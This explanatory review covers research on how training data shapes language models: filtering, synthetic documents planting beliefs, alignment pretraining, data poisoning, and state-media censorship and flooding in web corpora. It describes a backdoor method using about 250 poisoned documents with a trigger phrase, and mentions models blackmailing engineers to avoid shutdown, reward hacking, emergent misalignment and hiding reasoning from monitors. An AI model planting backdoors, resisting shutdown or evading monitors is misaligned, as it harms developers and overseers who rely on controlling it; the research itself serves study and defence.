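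The researchers also blame their method, in which Claude rewrote each passage separately. Suppose 100 papers name the same gene, and each rewrite picks one of 50 wrong names at random. Each wrong name would appear in about two papers, so training would push the model towards giving each a probability of about 2 percent, which is hardly different from not knowing the name. If all 100 papers used the same wrong name, training would push the model towards near certainty in that name.

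### Documents that agree with each other

O'Brien and colleagues took the idea from Anthropic, whose researchers had demonstrated it earlier in 2025. The technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, starts with a description of an imaginary world in which a chosen claim is true. A language model writes many documents set in that world, and the researchers fine-tune a finished model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Believe It or Not* that the technique often, but not always, makes models genuinely believe the claim.

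*Believe It or Not* also tested which features of the documents matter. The test began with poor documents that contradicted the imaginary world, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. Claude then revised them, focusing on a different feature each time. It found that consistency with the imaginary world and direct statements of the claim mattered most, and realism mattered much less. Making the people and institutions in the documents seem more or less credible had no strong effect. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat.

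This supports O'Brien and colleagues' explanation. In their weak version they aimed for plausibility, which seems to matter little, and they didn't aim for consistency in either version. But the two projects differed in other ways too. Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned finished models on a chosen set of claims, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to corrupt thousands of papers' worth of facts during the last stage of pretraining. To do that consistently, they would have needed something like a false virology textbook, and a check that every document agreed with it. Their result shows that one crude method failed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether better false documents would improve on filtering.

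### Removing bad behaviour

Developers also filter training data to change how a model usually behaves, and this is still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining. But two projects from 2025 suggest that removing harmful text can weaken some safeguards.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models trained on different amounts of toxic text, such as abuse. Models trained on more of it became better at recognising it, and their internal representation of toxicity became less mixed up with other features. They produced more toxic text at first, but methods for reducing toxicity then worked better on them. This makes sense if those methods depend on the model distinguishing toxic text from other text. However, too much toxic text could make the models harder to steer.

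*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a compromise between keeping harmful text and discarding it. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrote unsafe passages to explain their risks, with each sentence safe to read on its own. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. The method removes the original wording but adds new text on the same subject.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two small models from that project, one trained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Both had been through post-training. This table gives their scores for complying with harmful requests, where higher is worse:

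| Attack | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The filtered model behaved better than the unfiltered one when no one was trying to misdirect it. However, a prompt filled with examples of harmful requests being answered was more effective at getting harmful answers from the filtered model, and fine-tuning was about equally effective on both. These models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The filtered model's download name includes the word "rephrase", which suggests that its training data included rewritten passages, in which case the comparison tested rewriting as well as removal.

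Adding text backfired here too. The researchers trained both models on examples of agreeing to harmful requests but giving incompetent help, hoping the models would learn the incompetence. The filtered model's compliance score without any attack rose from 0.00 to 0.27, apparently because it had learned to agree.

### Adding accounts of well-behaved AI

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models from several companies have sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The web contains many stories about AI systems that do such things, and models might be imitating them. Some evidence suggests that descriptions alone can change behaviour. In preliminary work at Anthropic, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models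 on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, without giving examples of it. This training could make the models exploit such flaws either more often or less often.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of adding and removing text. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed in the text about AI in their training data, and used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the baseline.

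To remove text about AI, the researchers used a blocklist that flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents. Some terms, such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", were enough to remove a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". To add text, the researchers had language models write millions of research papers, news articles, stories and other documents in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice. These made up about 1 percent of the training data. In one set of documents the AI chose the aligned action, meaning the one its developers would want, and in the other it chose the misaligned one.

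The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
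|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned AI added | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Before post-training, adding text about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while removing text reduced them by 14. Adding text also helped on questions that had no matching documents, so the model had not just memorised answers. Doing both was slightly better than adding text alone, but not after post-training.

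Tice and colleagues suggest that removal had less effect because it left the model with almost no examples of AI systems in such situations. The documents they added often showed an AI considering the bad option and explaining why it chose the good one, so the model learned about both. This resembles the finding that toxic text can help a model learn to avoid toxicity. After post-training, the model that had read additional documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. But when the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the model still made misaligned choices about 45 percent of the time, more than the unfiltered model, so this benefit is not dependable.

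The comparison somewhat favored adding text. The researchers wrote the added documents with the test's situations in mind, whereas the blocklist removed all kinds of text about AI, including harmless technical articles. The questions without matching documents are a fairer test, but they came from the same question-writing process and covered similar risks. A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the unfiltered model's 45 percent is close to chance. It is weak evidence that stories about dangerous machines had made the model more inclined toward bad behavior.

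The added text had a fairly narrow effect and hardly changed the models' scores on standard personality traits such as extraversion. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar pattern for politics. After researchers fine-tuned models on liberal or conservative conversations, the models' opinions shifted less on questions further from the training text, although their results on a test of gender bias still changed.

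Adding text also reduced general ability more than removing it did. Average scores on seven tests fell from 49 to 45 percent when the researchers added aligned documents throughout training, and to 48 percent when they removed text about AI. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so they didn't repeat the runs to see how much scores vary by chance.

### Does removal work only for knowledge?

*Safety Pretraining* and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues quote the *Safety Pretraining* slogan, "Safety is not about censorship", but think this applies to tendencies such as rudeness, not to precise scientific knowledge.

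The best evidence for this distinction is that the same attack, putting examples in the prompt, had opposite results against the two filters. When the prompt contained 16 biology questions with their correct answers, the model trained with the biology filter still scored lower than the unfiltered one. When the prompt contained examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filter for harmful text made the model more compliant. Examples can show a model which behaviour to produce, and any model trained on ordinary conversation has probably learned to be obliging, but 16 answered questions about viruses don't contain the answer to a different question.

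Removal does affect a model's tendencies. Tice and colleagues' filter considerably reduced misaligned choices before post-training, and the filtered model from *Safety Pretraining* complied less when nobody attacked it. Removal seems able to change how a model behaves by default, but it does little to stop someone from changing the behaviour back.

Added text has a similar weakness. The benefit of the aligned documents lasted when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on more than 700 million tokens of programming examples and multiple-choice questions. But fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data (bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports) made all four models they tested behave badly on unrelated subjects, including the one trained on documents about aligned AI. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. When asked what it would do as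 ruler of the world, one model recommended "absolute censorship".

The distinction between knowledge and tendencies is therefore useful, but researchers proposed it to explain results that seemed to conflict, and haven't tested it in otherwise similar models. The biology models were larger than the *Safety Pretraining* models and hadn't been through post-training. A better experiment would remove both a body of facts and a kind of behaviour from one corpus, train a model on what remains, and test whether the same attacks bring back either one.

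Some targets involve both a tendency and knowledge. A model may tend to hide its reasoning from a monitor, and it will do this better if it knows how the monitor works. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers could still remove detailed discussions of monitoring methods while adding examples of good behaviour.

### How much text does it take?

Because a model is trained on the whole corpus, a small number of added documents can affect it if nothing else in the corpus competes with them. The effect of flooding a social media feed, by contrast, depends mainly on the added posts' share of the total.

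Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, demonstrated this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

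Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They instead planted a fixed number of documents (100, 250 or 500), whatever the size of the corpus, and trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

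With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size tested, though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training tokens. The attack didn't succeed with 100 documents.

A likely reason is that only other documents containing the trigger could weaken the effect of the planted ones. The trigger presumably appeared almost nowhere else, so gibberish followed it nearly every time, however large the corpus was. If someone instead planted 250 false documents about a battle that 100,000 others described correctly, only about 0.25 percent of the documents about the battle would be false, and the model would probably give the true account most of the time.

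Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents could change a model's view of a well-known subject. They found the same dependence on the number of documents for a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. When they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered far more than the amount of other data. All of these are simple responses to a specific trigger, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour would require more documents. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

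Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens to change a general tendency, far more than the 420,000 in the 250 planted documents. They didn't look for the smallest amount that would work, but several of their results suggest that volume was not the main factor. Adding 500 million tokens in the last 1 percent of training reduced misaligned choices to 1 percent, compared with 9 percent when they spread ten times as much text throughout training. After post-training, the rates were similar, at 15 and 13 percent.

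The content of the documents mattered too. The researchers tried about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include friendly AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than the smaller set of documents about high-stakes choices. Much of a story is scenery and plot, and a friendly AI companion doesn't show what an AI should do when someone is about to shut it down. The Chinese government's cheerleading posts can distract readers from a subject without mentioning it, but text added to a training corpus seems to work best when it is directly about the behaviour in question.

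An attack that needs only a small, fixed number of documents is also hard to stop by removing them. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of planted documents. An attacker who needed 250 to survive would have to plant about 25,000, which is a hundred times as many but still a tiny part of a large corpus. If the filter didn't recognise that kind of document at all, 250 would be enough.

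## What happens when a model learns from a web that states have censored and flooded?

China blocked Wikipedia to keep people from reading it, but the block also changed the text that developers use for training. The Firewall blocked the Chinese-language edition on and off for years, and has blocked all of it since 19 May 2015. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, cite an estimate that the site lost about 3 million page views a day as a result. After an earlier block in 2005, even contributors outside the mainland wrote less, because they had lost many of their readers.

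Mainland readers mostly used a similar encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, instead. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size attracted developers of Chinese language software. Baike checks every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register their real names. For pages on leaders, politics and the military, it accepts only government media such as Xinhua as sources. It has no entries on the 1989 crackdown or Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders, and when the researchers tried to create them, the site returned an error.

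### Two encyclopedias

Before today's language models, many programs represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers estimated from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Yang and Roberts took two sets of embeddings that another team had made by the same method, one from Baike and one from Chinese Wikipedia. They scored each word *t* by how much closer it was to a set of positive words *a* than to a set of negative words *b*:

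*s*(*t*) = average of cos(*t*, *a*) − average of cos(*t*, *b*)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Yang and Roberts used two sets of positive and negative words. One came from themes in Party propaganda, which presents China as stable and prosperous and Western democracies as chaotic and declining. The other was a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words.

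The table shows the average score in Baike minus the average in Wikipedia, in standard deviations. A minus sign means Baike was less favourable. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.8 large.

| Group of words | Stability or chaos | Approval or disapproval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
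| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

In Baike, words for freedom and protest were closer to words for chaos, but no closer to disapproving words in general. The last row shows that dissidents' names were, if anything, associated with more favourable words in Baike on the general dictionary, which is the opposite of what Yang and Roberts had expected. They suspect that Baike has too little text about these people to give their names clear associations. Of 18 such people, 12 had more pages linking to them on Wikipedia than on Baike, although Wikipedia is much smaller. Propaganda may therefore lead a model to associate the Party with favourable words, while deletion may leave it with few associations of any kind for the Party's critics.

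To see whether this mattered, Yang and Roberts used the embeddings in programs that sorted news headlines into good and bad news. They trained the programs on the same labelled headlines, so only the embeddings differed. The best Baike version was right 82.8 percent of the time and the best Wikipedia version 81.6 percent, but they made different mistakes. In all three kinds of program they tried, the Baike versions rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. For example, one Baike version labelled as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Ratings of headlines about surveillance and the Party itself mostly showed no clear difference.

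A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one encyclopedia to the other. However, Yang and Roberts acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of censorship. Many of Wikipedia's Chinese writers live outside the mainland and would probably describe democracy differently even if nobody censored Baike.

### Copies of official articles

Embeddings of this kind are now old technology, and modern chatbots learn from far more than an encyclopedia. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models*, report six studies of chatbots and their training data, which *Nature* published in May 2026. Roberts is also one of the researchers. Their evidence varies in kind:

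| Study | What the researchers did | Main result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open training corpus for official Chinese text | Found it in 1.64% of Chinese documents | Direct count |
| 2 | Gave commercial models the first half of official phrases | The models completed 3% to almost 10% | Indirect sign of what was in the training data |
| 3 | Trained a small model on official articles | Its answers favoured the government more almost 80% of the time | Causal experiment |
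| 4 | Asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English | Judges found the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time | Causal for language, not for state media |
| 5 | Repeated this with real users' questions | Same direction | As in study 4 |
| 6 | Compared 37 countries | Less press freedom went with more favourable answers | Correlation |

The researchers searched CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web text with about 189 million documents in Chinese, for two kinds of state-coordinated media. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, from the earlier study of Chinese newspapers. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. A program compared sequences of five words and counted two documents as a match if they shared enough of them that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a third.

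About 3.1 million documents matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The higher percentages matter more than the overall rate because what a model learns about a Party congress depends mostly on documents about Party congresses. If a quarter of those repeat official wording, documents on unrelated subjects do little to offset it.

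Waight and colleagues put the total at about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, a figure that has since been repeated without its definition. It compares copies of official text anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site, so it leaves out copies of Wikipedia text elsewhere. When the researchers searched for copied text from both sources, a fairer comparison, official articles were still 12 times as common, which is a large gap.

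Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news address. The rest were on other sites, where people and companies had repeated official wording. Roberts had found the same kind of spread when she searched the web for sentences from coordinated newspaper articles.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what text their models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted it as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the original. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed the phrases from state-coordinated media at least as often as the others.

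Official Chinese prose is formulaic, so a model might complete a phrase correctly without having seen it. To check, the researchers estimated how predictable the phrases were and found official phrases harder to predict than ordinary ones, so the models had probably seen them in training. But a model can reproduce a slogan without supporting it in other answers, and may have learned it from a foreign newspaper that quoted it.

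### Does official text change the answers?

The third study is the only one that changed the training data and measured what happened. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled media, similar in subject, year and length;
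- other web pages from CulturaX, without any that matched official text.

They then fine-tuned every version to follow the same English instructions and asked each one 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than before almost 80 percent of the time when the researchers asked in Chinese. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but less so. State-controlled newspapers cover the same events in scripted and unscripted articles, so the larger effect of the scripted ones suggests that the wording of the scripts had an effect of its own.

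When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both said yes. The version trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system. The version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy".

The 80 percent measures how often the answer changed, not by how much. If training made every answer very slightly warmer and the judge noticed each time, the score would be 100 percent. The autocracy answers show that at least one of the changes was large.

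Two features of the experiment probably made the effect bigger than it would be in a commercial model. The official articles came last, and later training data tends to influence models more. Tice and colleagues found something similar when they added documents about well-behaved AI near the end of pretraining. Llama 2 had also been trained on very little other Chinese text that could dilute the effect of the new articles. A commercial model is trained on official articles mixed with millions of other Chinese pages, including Taiwanese newspapers and overseas blogs. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but present it only as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

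The effect was strongest in the language of the added text. Training on articles in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, also shifted answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. These languages share some tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted too, but less than Chinese ones. This difference gave the researchers a way to look for traces of state media in models whose training data they couldn't see. If official text had influenced a commercial model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

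### One question, two languages

In the main version of this test, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that both appeared in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which language each was originally in. They picked the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. For 191 questions that weren't about China, they picked it 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would give, so the difference can't be explained by GPT-3.5 simply being more polite in Chinese.

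The researchers then used language models to judge answers from more models and about more countries. The answer to the question asked in Chinese was more favourable to China 72.6 percent of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Chinese state media treat Russia and North Korea more gently than Western media do, so these results fit the explanation that the models had absorbed the state media's view.

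The fifth study found the same pattern using real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Waight and colleagues also looked at how Chinese-speaking users brought politics into conversations with ChatGPT. Half of these requests were for help writing text, such as school essays or work documents, and 30 percent were for information or opinions. Some of what the model writes therefore probably ends up in documents under somebody else's name.

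These tests show that changing the language changes the answer, but they can't establish that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even in text free of official influence. A model might also have learned in post-training to adjust its tone to the user's presumed nationality. The pretraining experiment makes the state-media explanation more likely, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude comes from official text.

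In the last study, the researchers looked beyond China. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Iceland, that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their national language, because one government's media policy can then affect much of the text in that language. They asked about 134 questions on each country's politics, in its own language and in English. Where the press was less free, by the Reporters Without Borders index, the answers in the national language were more favourable to the people in power than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

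The pattern held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so models were not generally more flattering in the languages of unfree countries. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer, and their people tend to write different amounts online and about different things. With only 37 countries, it is hard to separate these influences from government control of the media.

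By the time *Nature* published the studies, the companies had retired most of the models tested, so the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers' article in Good Authority, presents a new audit of 38 countries with GPT-5.5, in which the relation with press freedom was again strong. The researchers also report that the newer models, now including DeepSeek and Grok, gave the same overall results. The newer models completed many more of the memorised phrases than the older ones did. Because larger models memorise more of everything, this increase alone doesn't mean that official text has become more influential.

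The reruns make it unlikely that the results were specific to the models of 2023 and 2024. They don't strengthen the causal argument, which still rests on two fairly small Llama models. The experiment added official text but did not restore what censors had removed, and nobody has tested the effect of deletion in the same way. A researcher could do so by training one copy of a model on the Chinese web as it is and another on the same web plus an archive of deleted posts, then comparing how well each answers questions about the subjects in the archive.

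Good Authority reports no evidence that governments had tried to influence language models in this way, though the researchers expect them to try. Newspaper readers can often recognise an official article, but a chatbot's answer has no headline or front page to reveal its source. Flooding loses influence when readers recognise it as propaganda, and it may regain some of that influence when a model rephrases it.

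### Turning crawlers away

Publishers outside China have also changed the supply of news that developers can freely use. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large open corpus for training language models, for articles from state media. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets like Russia's RT. They took the outlets, and a judgement of how much the government controlled each one, from an existing database, State Media Monitor.

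They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Many were copies, because a crawler often collects the same page again months later and FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Removing the repeats left 58 million articles. English had much more repetition than other languages, and its total fell from 79 million articles to 21 million.

Among state-media pages in English, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. That does not mean that propaganda was taking over the web. All state media together fell from 0.36 percent of English pages to 0.19 percent over the same years. Multiplying these shares by the size of the crawls gives a rough idea of what happened:

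| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from controlled outlets | about 300,000 | about 350,000 |
| Pages from independent outlets | about 470,000 | about 21,000 |

Controlled outlets supplied far more pages around 2017 than at the beginning, but only slightly more at the end. By then, independent outlets had nearly vanished.

Li and colleagues describe two jumps in the controlled share of pages. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In the later jump, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. They attribute this to publishers opting out of web crawling. They date the later jump to late 2024, but in their own figures the controlled share was already about 80 percent by late spring that year.

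A publisher usually opts out by placing a short file on its website with a request that crawlers not collect its pages. People can still open the pages, but a crawler that complies collects none of them, so the effect on the model is the same as deletion. For the developer, an opt-out is more like friction, because the company can still pay the publisher for a licence or find the same news elsewhere.

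Publishers have good reasons to do this, since they want payment for their work, and some are suing AI companies that used it without asking. A government that publishes news to influence opinion has the opposite interest. Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall and don't depend on the same revenue. If both sides keep following their interests, free training data will contain less and less independent news, even if no censor removes it.

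The explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues inferred it from page counts without checking which publishers had opted out or when. A change in how the crawler chose its pages could also have contributed.

Another problem is that Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 labels to every year, although governments gain and lose control of outlets over time. The biggest change was in the United States, where the label for the agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia changed from independent to controlled in 2025. That changed the label on more than half of the American pages, including those from years when the agency was still independent. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, but from 33 to 82 percent instead of from 39 to 93.

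"Controlled" also covers very different outlets. The English pages include 8.3 million from Russia, 4.6 million from Singapore, 3.6 million from Qatar, home of Al Jazeera, and 2.4 million from China. These governments have different aims, so their articles may partly counteract one another.

In some smaller languages, state media make up a much larger part of the web:

| Language | State media as share of all pages | Share of those from controlled outlets |
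|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure of 17.8 percent may include reporting that China tries to keep out of Xinjiang, because Radio Free Asia also counts as controlled under the 2025 labels. Radio Free Asia is an American broadcaster that is critical of Beijing and has published in Uyghur.

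The Chinese figure of 0.2 percent is lower than the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found, but the two teams counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. Only 12 percent of those copies were on known government or news sites, and 12 percent of 1.64 is almost exactly 0.2. The match is partly luck, because the teams used different corpora and lists of outlets. Still, it suggests that a developer who removed every page from official Chinese websites would leave most of the official text in place.

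### Filters against propaganda and for it

The developers of TildeOpen, a model from the Latvian company Tilde, ran into this problem with Russian text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how they prepared the model's training data, which covers 34 European languages. They began with lists of web addresses that spread propaganda or disinformation, drawing on bans in the European Union by bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. Those bans were meant to keep people from reading the sites, but using them as a blocklist for training data amounts to targeted deletion.

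After removing these sites, the developers still found Russian documents with strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian content. They used a program to sort the Russian text into 200 groups by vocabulary, then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. These groups made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

The method selects text by subject, because vocabulary is a poor guide to which side a writer takes. A Kremlin columnist and an exiled Russian journalist writing about the same battle use many of the same words, so the filter would probably group them together. It would probably also group a tirade against gay people with a page of advice for gay teenagers. The filter therefore tends to remove both sides of an argument, as Chinese censors do when dealing with a protest.

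The model can still learn about the war in Ukraine from its Ukrainian, Latvian and English text. But if training text mostly affects answers in its own language, as it did in the experiment with Llama, someone who asks in Russian may get a vaguer answer than someone who asks in Latvian. A more careful filter would score each document for its claims or stance instead of its subject, but it would cost more, and somebody would have to decide which claims count as propaganda. Yang and Roberts raised the same difficulty in 2021, asking what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like and how anyone would test for it.

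China's rules of August 2023 cover an AI service's training data as well as its answers, which gives Chinese companies a reason to leave out text that the regulator would object to. Any such filtering evidently didn't remove all of this text from the training data of DeepSeek's R1, since Qiu and colleagues found that the model's reasoning sometimes covered censored topics that its answers left out.

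None of these filters affects what a model reads when it searches. Li and colleagues tested how retrieved articles change a model's answers, using 720 questions about which country owns disputed territories such as Crimea. Four models answered with the help of articles from Wikipedia or from the claimants' state media. Wikipedia articles brought the English answers closer to Wikipedia's position in seven of eight comparisons. State media moved the English answers further from that position in eight of 16 comparisons and closer in two.

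Answers in different languages diverged most when a model was given only English-language articles from the state media of the country whose language the question was in. A question in Russian, for instance, would bring up articles that Russian outlets had written for foreigners. Those articles may be more slanted than the ones for domestic readers, or English text may influence the models more. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

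When the models were given articles from all the countries claiming a territory, their answers in different languages agreed with each other more often, but they matched Wikipedia less often than in any other condition.
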